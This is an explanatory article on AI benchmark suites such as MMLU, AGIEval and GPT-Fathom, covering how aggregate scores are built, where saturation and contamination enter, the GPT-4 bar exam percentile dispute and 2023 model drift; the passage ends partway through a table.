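# Benchmark suites for comparing AI models across generations, and what their aggregate scores can show

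## What is an evaluation suite, and what does its total score claim?

An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks that researchers run together to test several abilities of an AI model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, one benchmark consists of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, and another consists of programming exercises that a computer checks automatically. A suite might include both and thirty more. The models tested are foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that people can apply to many tasks. Nearly all are language models, which take in text and produce text.

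Developers release these models in generations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, followed by the GPT-3.5 series and then GPT-4 in March 2023. Laboratories, customers and governments that have to plan around AI want to know how much each generation improves on the last. They commonly use an aggregate score, a single number computed from a model's results on several benchmarks. Producing that number takes many decisions, which are easiest to see by following one benchmark question through the whole process.

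### From one question to one number

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one high school mathematics question about made-up units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The model has to work out how many daps equal 42 baps, choosing from (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps.

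Testers put the question inside a longer prompt, which is the text that goes into the model. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about high school mathematics, followed by two solved questions and then the one about daps, with the word "Answer:" at the end. Testing with a few worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot testing, and testing without any is called zero-shot. The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% of MMLU right with worked examples but about 37.7% without them. Testers can also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, so that a line like "42 baps are 70 yaps" appears before the letter. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that it helps most when a large model faces a hard problem with several steps.

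Next, the tester has to extract an answer from the model's output. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most likely. The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a program search the response for a final answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, call these white-box and black-box evaluation, and point out that a weak model can score very differently under the two. It will get about a quarter of the questions right by luck under white-box evaluation, where only the four letters count, but under black-box evaluation it may never produce a letter and so score zero. They chose the black-box method, put five worked examples in the prompt, and reported 34.3% on MMLU for GPT-3, almost ten points below the original figure for nominally the same model. Other details of the two runs may also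 have differed, so the extraction method may not explain the whole gap. The testing conditions are everything about a run except the model and the questions: the prompt, the worked examples, any tools, the time for thinking and the grading method.

The dap question scores 1 if the model answers C and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the mean over the test set's 14,079 questions. Even this first average combines very different results. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but 69% on US foreign policy and only 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing would earn. Other benchmarks score individual items differently. A programming exercise, for instance, counts as solved if the model's code passes a set of hidden tests.

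To get from benchmark scores to an aggregate, the usual method is a weighted mean:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is the model's score on one benchmark, each w is that benchmark's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose model A scores 70 on a knowledge test, 50 on a reading test and 30 on a coding test, while model B scores 70, 45 and 65. With equal weights, A's total is 50 and B's is 60. B is ten points ahead, although it tied A on knowledge and did slightly worse on reading.

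### Why a single benchmark will not do

A single benchmark would need no weights, but it covers only a narrow ability and does not stay useful for long. Multiple-choice history questions, for example, don't show whether a model can repair a program. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of test results, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that top models score so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them.

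Mathematics benchmarks are a simple example. GSM8K consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a hard American high school competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems written by mathematicians. In the table, the GPT-3 figure comes from Zheng and colleagues and the others come from Epoch AI. A dash means that no result was listed.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
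|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 12% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | – | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

No column in the table is useful for comparing all four models. GSM8K separated the first two well, since GPT-3 could solve about one problem in eight and GPT-4 more than nine in ten. That left only eight points for every later model. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, scored 91%, and the models of 2026 can only score within the same narrow range. The competition test was too hard for the earlier models. GPT-4 got 1% on it, so the test could not have shown the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by the time of GPT-5 scores were already close to the maximum.

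Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the relationship between a model's capability and its score as an S-curve. The score stays near chance while the model is far too weak for the test, climbs in the middle, and flattens out near 100%. Improvements are harder to detect near that ceiling. On a logistic curve, the kind of S-curve Epoch AI fits, an increase in capability that lifts a model from 50% to 62% would lift a model at 97% only to about 98.2%. Chance variation also shrinks near the ceiling, but not as fast as the gain does. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 12-point gain is about five and a half times its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation), while the 1.2-point gain is about 1.7 times its own, below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance.

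In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between first and fifth place by its estimated standard error and turned the ratio R into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which corresponds to a gap of at most 0.6 standard errors. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% already counted as saturated.

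The exact count deserves some caution because it depends on how noise is estimated. To keep a few huge test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so 1,000 questions count as about 32 and the estimated noise is large. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands. Saturation also isn't always a defect. If a benchmark is valid and the models have mastered its task, they should all score near the top, although the benchmark then can't be used to rank them.

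### From GLUE to the composite indices

Suites with a single headline score are older than ChatGPT. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by their unweighted average. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a suite of eight tasks, most of them new and harder. They weighted all eight equally because, they said, they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. Models roughly matched people on that suite in about another year. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress.

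MMLU shifted the emphasis from linguistic skill to knowledge, and it left models far more room to improve. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. BIG-bench, released in 2022, aimed for breadth, with more than 200 tasks. Researchers then used a series of filters to reduce it to 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). One filter, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), removed every task on which the best model already beat the average human rater. BBH remained useful for a few years, but by 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on it and developers had stopped reporting it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones.

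HELM addressed a different problem, that models had not been given the same tests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. The original papers on two prominent models, one from Google and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised coverage to 96.0%.

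The suites of 2023 compared models with humans and with older models. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) drew 20 tasks from exams such as college entrance and lawyer qualification tests, while GPT-Fathom tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on one set of benchmarks. Composite indices followed between 2024 and 2026, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the ECI from 41 benchmarks by inferring their relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, rather than by averaging scores. A model gets a higher ECI score by doing well on the harder benchmarks. The scale has no upper limit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

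### Four claims in one sentence

The statement "Model B scores 10 points more than model A, so it is more capable" contains four claims, any one of which can be false while the other three are true.

Treating a suite's total score as a measure of an ability assumes that the tests measure that ability. The degree to which they do is their construct validity, a term from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to infer traits they cannot observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on any particular mathematics benchmark. A model can sometimes score well without the ability a test is meant to measure. One BBH task, for example, asks which shape a piece of drawing code produces. Kazemi and colleagues noticed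 that the answer was a triangle whenever the code held three line commands, so a model could get those items right by counting the commands.

The sentence also holds only if both models were tested under comparable conditions. If B had worked examples, a calculator and an hour to think, and A had to answer at once, the set-up accounts for part of the ten-point difference. Prompts alone can change scores a great deal. Liang and colleagues mention accuracies from 30% to 80% for one model on one task, depending on the details of few-shot prompting. This problem especially affects comparisons across generations, because testing practices change along with the models.

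The rule for combining the scores must also be defensible. In the made-up example above, B led A by ten points when the three tests had equal weights. Counting the reading test twice cuts that lead to 6.25 points, and counting only reading puts A ahead, even though neither model's answers have changed. Anyone who cites the total is therefore also vouching for the weights, or for whatever statistical model replaces them.

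The gain must also carry over to tasks that neither model has seen. Training data may contain the test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. A model that had seen the dap question with its solution could answer "C" without converting anything. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark's style and subject matter without leaking any of its questions. A model has overfitted to a benchmark when its gains there do not carry over to new tests of the same ability, much as a pupil who has drilled past papers may struggle when the exam format changes. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its own index, the ECI, which will overestimate models whose developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

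## How was AGIEval built from human exams, and what do exam scores mean for a model?

Exam boards have long written questions that sort people by ability, and universities and employers already act on the results. In April 2023, Zhong and colleagues at Microsoft used such questions to build AGIEval, a suite of 20 tasks with 8,062 questions in English and Chinese. They argued that earlier suites such as GLUE mainly used artificial datasets to test particular machine skills, and that exams are closer to the problems people have to solve. They also wanted results that others could check. OpenAI had just published GPT-4's scores on a range of human exams without releasing the questions or the model's answers.

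### How the Microsoft team assembled the questions

AGIEval includes questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, which about 12 million students take each year, and from the American SAT, which about 1.7 million take. It also draws on the LSAT (the American law school admission test), the GRE and GMAT (tests for graduate and business school applicants), Chinese exams for lawyers and civil servants, and American school mathematics competitions.

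| Exam | Tasks | Questions | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | 9 | 2,080 | Public websites |
| SAT | 2 | 426 | Public websites |
| LSAT | 3 | 1,000 | Earlier datasets of exams from 1991 to 2016 |
| Chinese lawyer qualification | 2 | 2,000 | JEC-QA dataset |
| Chinese civil service | 2 | 1,302 | LogiQA dataset |
| GRE and GMAT algebra | 1 | 254 | AQuA-RAT dataset |
| Mathematics competitions | 1 | 1,000 | MATH dataset |

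Only the Gaokao and SAT questions were newly collected for AGIEval. The other nine tasks, which hold 69% of the questions, came from published datasets. Two of these tasks use the same set of civil service problems, because LogiQA's English questions are translations of its Chinese ones. The 2,000 law questions came from JEC-QA's training set because its official test set is not public.

The team removed every question that needs a human marker, such as an essay, and kept multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, which a program can grade the same way every time. AGIEval therefore leaves out the parts of an exam in which candidates must construct their own argument.

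### Where the human scores come from

Each AGIEval task has an average and a top human score, which average 67 and 91 across the suite. For the Gaokao, SAT, LSAT and AQuA-RAT, Zhong and colleagues rescaled the exam scores of the median candidate and of candidates in the top 1% so that full marks equal 100. No group of people sat AGIEval itself to produce the human scores. The SAT and LSAT figures are the same for every section of each exam, so the average human score is 66 on both SAT tasks and 56 on all three LSAT tasks. The Gaokao averages differ by subject, from 64 in history to 73 in mathematics.

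A rescaled exam score isn't quite the same as the percentage of questions a model gets right. SAT totals run from 400 to 1,600, so a candidate who got everything wrong would still have 25% of the full score. The Gaokao score for Chinese language includes the essay, which AGIEval dropped.

For MATH, LogiQA and JEC-QA, the AGIEval team copied human results from the papers that introduced those datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MATH, gave 20 of its problems to a handful of university students. The "average" human score of 40 came from one student who did not like mathematics, and the "top" score of 90 came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

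Zhong and colleagues call the human figures "a useful approximation of human test-taker ability" but add that they do not capture the full range of a candidate's skills and knowledge. The overall average of 67 does not describe any real group of people, because it mixes Chinese school leavers, American law school applicants and a single mathematics test-taker who did not especially like the subject.

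### What the models scored in 2023

The team tested three OpenAI models: Text-Davinci-003 from the GPT-3.5 series, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They ran each model on the suite under four prompting conditions, with or without worked examples (usually five) and with or without chain-of-thought prompting. In the zero-shot chain-of-thought condition, the model received the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and wrote an explanation. The team then put that explanation into a second prompt that asked for the answer.

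| Condition | Text-Davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 38.1 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| Zero-shot, chain-of-thought | 37.4 | 43.2 | 58.4 |
| Few-shot | 41.2 | 44.4 | 59.2 |
| Few-shot, chain-of-thought | 40.4 | 45.0 | 61.3 |

GPT-4 led by more than ten points in every condition, and all three models scored below the human average of 67. The average scores seem to vary little between conditions, partly because large effects on individual tests cancel out. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4's score from 64.6% to 95.0% on SAT Math but lowered Text-Davinci-003's from 40.5% to 30.0% on Gaokao biology. On LogiQA, it raised GPT-4's score by 8.5 points in English and lowered it by 1.3 points on the Chinese originals. Worked examples cut GPT-4's score on MATH from 35.7% to 15.1%, for reasons that are not obvious.

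The spread across tasks was just as wide. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 beat the average human score on nine of the 20 tasks, including both SAT tasks and Gaokao English, where it got 92.5%. It got 34.4% on LSAT analytical reasoning, which consists of puzzles with constraints, such as placing eight books on three shelves so that every shelf holds at least two and the bottom shelf holds more than the top one. ChatGPT got 22.6% on these puzzles, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five answer options.

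AGIEval also tested models on the SAT English questions without the reading passages. With four options per question, a model that relies on the passage should score about 25%. GPT-4 still scored 51.0% zero-shot and 63.6% with worked examples, compared with 88.8% in both settings when it had the passage. So some of its reading score must come from something other than reading the passage. The wording of the options may give answers away, or the texts or even the questions may have been in its training data. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 scored only 25.2% without the passage, while the weaker ChatGPT scored 45.6%. GPT-4 may have detected while reasoning that the passage was missing and not chosen an answer, in which case its low score reflects caution.

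The headline averages include this odd result. They cover 21 rows because Zhong and colleagues counted the run without passages as if it were another task. They listed the usual human score of 66 beside it, although SAT candidates always get the passage. Without that row, GPT-4's average would be 60.0 instead of the published 58.4.

To find out why models failed, the team sampled ChatGPT's wrong answers, aiming for 100 per task, though some tasks must have had fewer (ChatGPT made only about 46 errors on SAT English). PhD students and professional researchers read each explanation and judged whether the model had understood the question, recalled the right knowledge, reasoned correctly and calculated correctly. Understanding scored well even in these failed attempts, and reasoning scored lowest. In one LSAT problem ChatGPT confused a sufficient condition with a necessary one, and in another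 it ignored the "if" clause of a rule. Gaps in knowledge were mostly in specialised fields such as law and biology. Because the graders saw only wrong answers, their marks don't measure how often ChatGPT reasoned well overall.

### Who still uses AGIEval

AGIEval remains in use mainly as a test of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants or agents. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, three base models scored 80.1, 82.6 and 83.1 on AGIEval without worked examples. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports scores of 75.65 and 68.62 on the English part for the two models in its title. In November 2026, *No Second Run* still included the English part among 13 benchmarks for a base model with 30 billion parameters.

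AGIEval no longer separates the strongest base models well. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller one, yet it led by only half a point on AGIEval. DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 as ties. On a test of short factual questions, the same two models scored 55.2 and 30.1.

Developers also disagree on what AGIEval measures. DeepSeek lists it under world knowledge, NVIDIA under general knowledge, and *No Second Run* under reasoning. *Complete-muE* (2026), on a method for training large models, uses three AGIEval tasks, including LSAT logical reasoning, and lists them as reading comprehension. All these labels are defensible because the exams mix the abilities. But the same three-point gain could be reported as a gain in "world knowledge" or in "reasoning", and a reader would draw quite different conclusions about a new model depending on the label.

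Comparing scores between reports is even riskier. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports AGIEval scores of 78.73 for NVIDIA's own base model and 70.13 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base. DeepSeek reported 80.1 for V3.2-Base, a closely related model. NVIDIA used only the English tasks, with three or five worked examples and chain-of-thought prompting, whereas DeepSeek gave no examples and labelled its result only "AGIEval". Each figure may be right for its own set-up, but putting DeepSeek's number into NVIDIA's table would reverse the order of the two models.

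The name also covers several versions of the data. The Microsoft team later released version 1.1, which added 2023 Gaokao questions in chemistry, biology and physics and corrected annotation errors. It also changed the law and physics tasks so that every multiple-choice question has exactly one right answer. Some had previously had several, which makes guessing harder and may explain part of the low scores on those tasks in 2023. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, offers a copy with 8,269 questions that still treats the law and physics tasks as having multiple answers. The English part often has eight multiple-choice tasks with 2,546 questions, as in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025). The count reaches eight only if the SAT English questions without their passages are one of the tasks, so the unusual run from 2023 is now a regular part of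 the test.

### Does an exam score mean the same thing for a model?

Exams have some advantages over questions that researchers write for a benchmark. Professionals set them, the answers are official, and institutions rely on the results. Exam scores are also easier for outsiders to interpret, since many people know roughly how hard the SAT is, but few know how hard a benchmark like BBH is. Exam boards also produce new papers every year, so testers can use questions that a model cannot have seen if its training ended earlier.

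Exam scores are hard to interpret for a model because an exam tests only a sample of skills. Law schools use the LSAT because applicants who do well on it tend to do well in their studies, not because they need students who can arrange books on shelves. That tendency depends on how skills are correlated in people. Someone who gets 95% on SAT Math can usually handle other kinds of reasoning too, so a university can use the score to infer something about abilities the SAT didn't test.

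GPT-4's results did not follow that pattern. It scored 95.0% on SAT Math but 34.4% on the LSAT puzzles. On Gaokao mathematics, it answered 50.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 15.3% of the fill-in-the-blank ones. Guessing explains some of the gap between the two question formats, but probably not most of it. A teacher who saw only the SAT result would have predicted much better performance on the LSAT puzzles and Gaokao mathematics. The SAT score still accurately recorded which questions the model could answer, but it did not support the inferences about other abilities that people usually draw from exam scores. Researchers would have to justify those inferences separately for models, by checking whether their exam scores predict performance on other work.

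Using past papers weakens the inference further, because the Microsoft team found its Gaokao and SAT questions online with solutions, where anyone collecting training data could find them too. A student can also practise on old papers, but cannot read nearly all of them, as a model might.

### The bar exam percentile

The best-known human exam result of that period was GPT-4's on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to license lawyers. When the model launched, OpenAI said its score was around the top 10% of test takers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

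The comparison with people was the weak part. Martínez (2024) pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and that OpenAI cited no source for the ones it reported. A chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than the usual test-takers. On the July 2018 chart, GPT-4 would be at about the 68th percentile.

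Even the July field includes people who are retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates. Their average is 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark, calculated from the share of candidates who fail. This gives a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, and higher than the scores of about 62% of first-time candidates.

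Comparing GPT-4 with lawyers requires leaving out the candidates who failed. About 31% of first-time takers score below the passing mark of 270. Another 31% pass but score below GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of the 69% who pass (31/69). Martínez's results table also lists the 45th percentile, though his abstract lists the 48th. On the essays alone, GPT-4 reached only about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

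The essay score is itself doubtful. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam, graded GPT-4's essays against sample answers from Maryland. According to Martínez, they did not report using an official marking scheme or having trained as bar examiners, and at first they knew whose essays they were grading. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. Under the same normal distribution, if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 62nd to about the 52nd percentile of first-time candidates overall, but would still pass comfortably.

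The multiple-choice half held up much better. Martínez repeated it 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original. But the prompt affected the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam. The percentile gap is so large because many candidates have scores in that range.

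VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a news report on an early version of Martínez's paper, reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about whom to compare a model with, which no calculation can settle. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez arguing that the fairest group is first-time candidates, or those who pass if the percentile is meant to compare the model with actual lawyers. That seems right for the claim most readers took from the announcement, which was about lawyers rather than people retaking an exam.

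He also doubts that even a correct percentile would show competence in legal work. The exam covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble lawyers' daily work. Candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high rank means less than it would on the LSAT, where better scores help candidates get into better schools. GPT-4 could also draw on so much memorised text that, in his view, a closed-book exam was effectively open-book. This last argument is less clear-cut, because lawyers may also use whatever they remember in practice. It matters most if the model's knowledge fails to transfer from exam questions to real cases.

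Even so, performance improved between model generations. Martínez estimated that, against first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 stood at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. But the size of the jump depends heavily on the comparison group. For the same two sets of answers, it is about 80 percentile points in OpenAI's version, 67 against July test-takers, 60 against first-time candidates and 45 against those who passed.

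## What did GPT-Fathom find when it gave successive OpenAI models the same tests?

AGIEval compared three OpenAI models from late 2022 and early 2023. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Illinois traced progress further back with GPT-Fathom, a suite of more than 20 benchmarks. They tested OpenAI's models from the original GPT-3, called davinci, to GPT-4, along with Meta's Llama models, and used the same setting for every model on a given benchmark. The older OpenAI models had to be tested soon because OpenAI had announced that it would withdraw them.

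GPT-Fathom chose its benchmarks by four criteria. The suite should cover as many abilities as possible, use tests that were already popular, clearly separate strong models from weak ones, and match people's experience of using the models. The final suite had seven categories: knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, multilingual ability and safety.

GPT-Fathom extracted answers from the models' free-form responses using fixed rules that varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, it took the first number after "So the answer is" or, if there was none, the last number in the response. On MATH, it accepted only an answer that the model had put in a typeset box.

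The test conditions differed slightly between models. Some older models accepted only short prompts, so GPT-Fathom gave them as many worked examples as would fit. A few of the Llama scores came from prompts the team picked because they suited Llama.

### The path from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The table shows part of the results, in percent. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python exercises.

| Model | What it is | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
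|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Original GPT-3 | 12.1 | 34.3 | 39.1 | 0.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 after fine-tuning | 15.6 | 46.7 | 38.6 | 0.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | New base model, start of GPT-3.5 | 60.2 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 24.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | The same after fine-tuning | 47.3 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 29.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | The same after further fine-tuning | 59.4 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
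| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | ChatGPT model, March 2023 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 53.9 |
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 92.1 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 66.3 |

The largest jump on GSM8K, 48 points, came with code-davinci-002, well before ChatGPT. GPT-4 added another 32 points. Between those two models, scores fell as well as rose. For example, text-davinci-002 scored 13 points lower on GSM8K than its base model.

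The GPT-4 figures are close to those OpenAI published at launch, which were 67.0 on HumanEval and 86.4 on MMLU. The lowest scores are less trustworthy. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, davinci scored 5.5%, far below chance, because it often failed to produce a recognisable answer. Part of the improvement since GPT-3 therefore comes from models learning to answer in the expected form. Zheng and colleagues think this should count, since a model that can't follow instructions is less useful, but following instructions is a different ability from knowing Chinese law or chemistry.

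### What the scores suggest about training

OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 on both text and program code. Because the model also did much better on reasoning tests that contain no code, Zheng and colleagues suggest, citing other research, that code in the training data improves reasoning in general. They may well be right, but code-davinci-002 was an entirely new base model, and its training could have differed from GPT-3's in many other ways, such as the amount and quality of text. Comparing two released models can't separate these causes. That would require training two models that differ only in whether their data included code.

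The evidence on fine-tuning is better, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 share a base model with code-davinci-002. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good answers. It then made text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. Supervised fine-tuning helped the weaker GPT-3 on most tests, but it slightly hurt the stronger base model on most tests other than coding.

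For coding, the team had each model write 100 programs per exercise. If c out of n programs pass the tests, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs passes is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Suppose 25 of a model's 100 programs pass on some exercise. Its pass@1 is 0.25, its pass@10 about 0.95 and its pass@100 is 1. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds on the first try, and pass@100 whether it can find a solution at all.

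| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 24.2 | 68.9 | 91.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 29.3 | 71.9 | 89.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 53.9 | 72.2 | 78.7 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 66.3 | 79.6 | 82.9 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled pass@1 between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 but left pass@100 almost unchanged. Zheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly helps the model solve in one try the problems it could already solve given many. This seems the most convincing of their inferences about training.

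GPT-Fathom also interprets the drop from 91.5 to 89.6 as a small "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability caused by fine-tuning. The drop amounts to about three exercises and depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The table uses a temperature of 0.8. In a separate run at 1.0, the tax disappears on pass@100, with text-davinci-003 scoring 92.7 and code-davinci-002 only 86.8.

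### The seesaw of 2023

OpenAI updated its models in June 2023 and kept the March versions available for a while under dated names. GPT-Fathom compared the two versions and found that some scores rose sharply while others fell, which it calls a seesaw. From March to June, gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 53.9 to 80.0 on HumanEval. On MATH, it fell 13 points, from 33.4 to 20.4, according to the paper's main results table, but 17 points, from 32.0 to 15.0, according to its text. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

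The gains and losses mostly cancel out in an average. Across the 23 benchmarks in the main table where a higher score is better, gpt-3.5-turbo's unweighted mean rose by only about 1.6 points, while changes on individual benchmarks ranged from −13.0 to +26.1.

GPT-Fathom overstates its main example of a decline in GPT-4. It reports that the model's score on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages, fell from 82.2 to 68.7. But the paper's own scores for the ten languages average 72.6 for the March version, so the fall is about four points. Most of that comes from Bengali, where the score dropped from 66.4 to 34.4, while scores in several other languages hardly changed.

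### Did the models get worse, or did their answers look different?

A model that writes correct answers in a new format can lose points without losing any ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the same March and June versions. Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and return "the code only". The share of responses that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in quotation marks that a chat window uses to display code, and these marks stopped the program from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for March. So GPT-4 probably wrote better code in June, even though its raw score was much lower.

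The effect also worked in the other direction. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The software around the model required a fixed answer format and failed to parse the March version's responses even when they contained the right answer.

Their most famous result was about prime numbers. Asked whether numbers like 17,077 are prime and told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 84.0% right in March and 51.1% in June. The prompt was the same, but the March version wrote about 640 characters per answer and the June version about four, just enough for "[No]". Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap appeared only when the March version wrote out its steps.

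Journalists wrote headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper contained no evidence that it was. They distinguish a model's capability, which it mostly acquires in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which cheap and frequent fine-tuning can change a great deal. A model may have a capability but not show it in response to a particular prompt.

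They also pointed out that the first version of the prime number test contained only primes. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". GPT-4 often listed the divisors to try, then answered without dividing by any of them. On this reading, all the models were equally bad at the task, and accuracy fell only because they guessed a different answer.

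The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a balanced set of 500 primes and 500 composites that Chen and colleagues used later. Their results seem to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not find the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and more than nine in ten of those have such a factor. The March version apparently could spot the easy composites when it wrote out its steps but was mostly guessing on the hard ones.

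James Zou, who co-wrote the drift paper, was cautious about the headlines. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

Format probably explains a good part of GPT-Fathom's seesaw on coding. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) tested models on the same HumanEval exercises and reports a pass@1 of 69.4 and a pass@100 of 94.0 for ChatGPT at temperature 0.8. GPT-Fathom reports 53.9 and 78.7 for the March version at the same temperature. The 2023 paper doesn't say which version of ChatGPT it used, but it first appeared in May of that year, so it probably tested the March version too. If so, more than half of the jump from 53.9 to 80.0 comes from how GPT-Fathom handled the March version's responses. The same paper reports that GPT-4 solved 88.4% of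 the exercises in one try, which is more than it solved in a hundred tries in GPT-Fathom.

In GPT-Fathom's tests, gpt-4-1106-preview, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, seems much worse at mathematics and reading than the first GPT-4. This result can be checked more cleanly than those for earlier models, because OpenAI later published its own testing code, *simple evals*, and a copy of the results at Ecosyste.ms covers the same model.

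| Benchmark | GPT-Fathom | OpenAI's simple evals |
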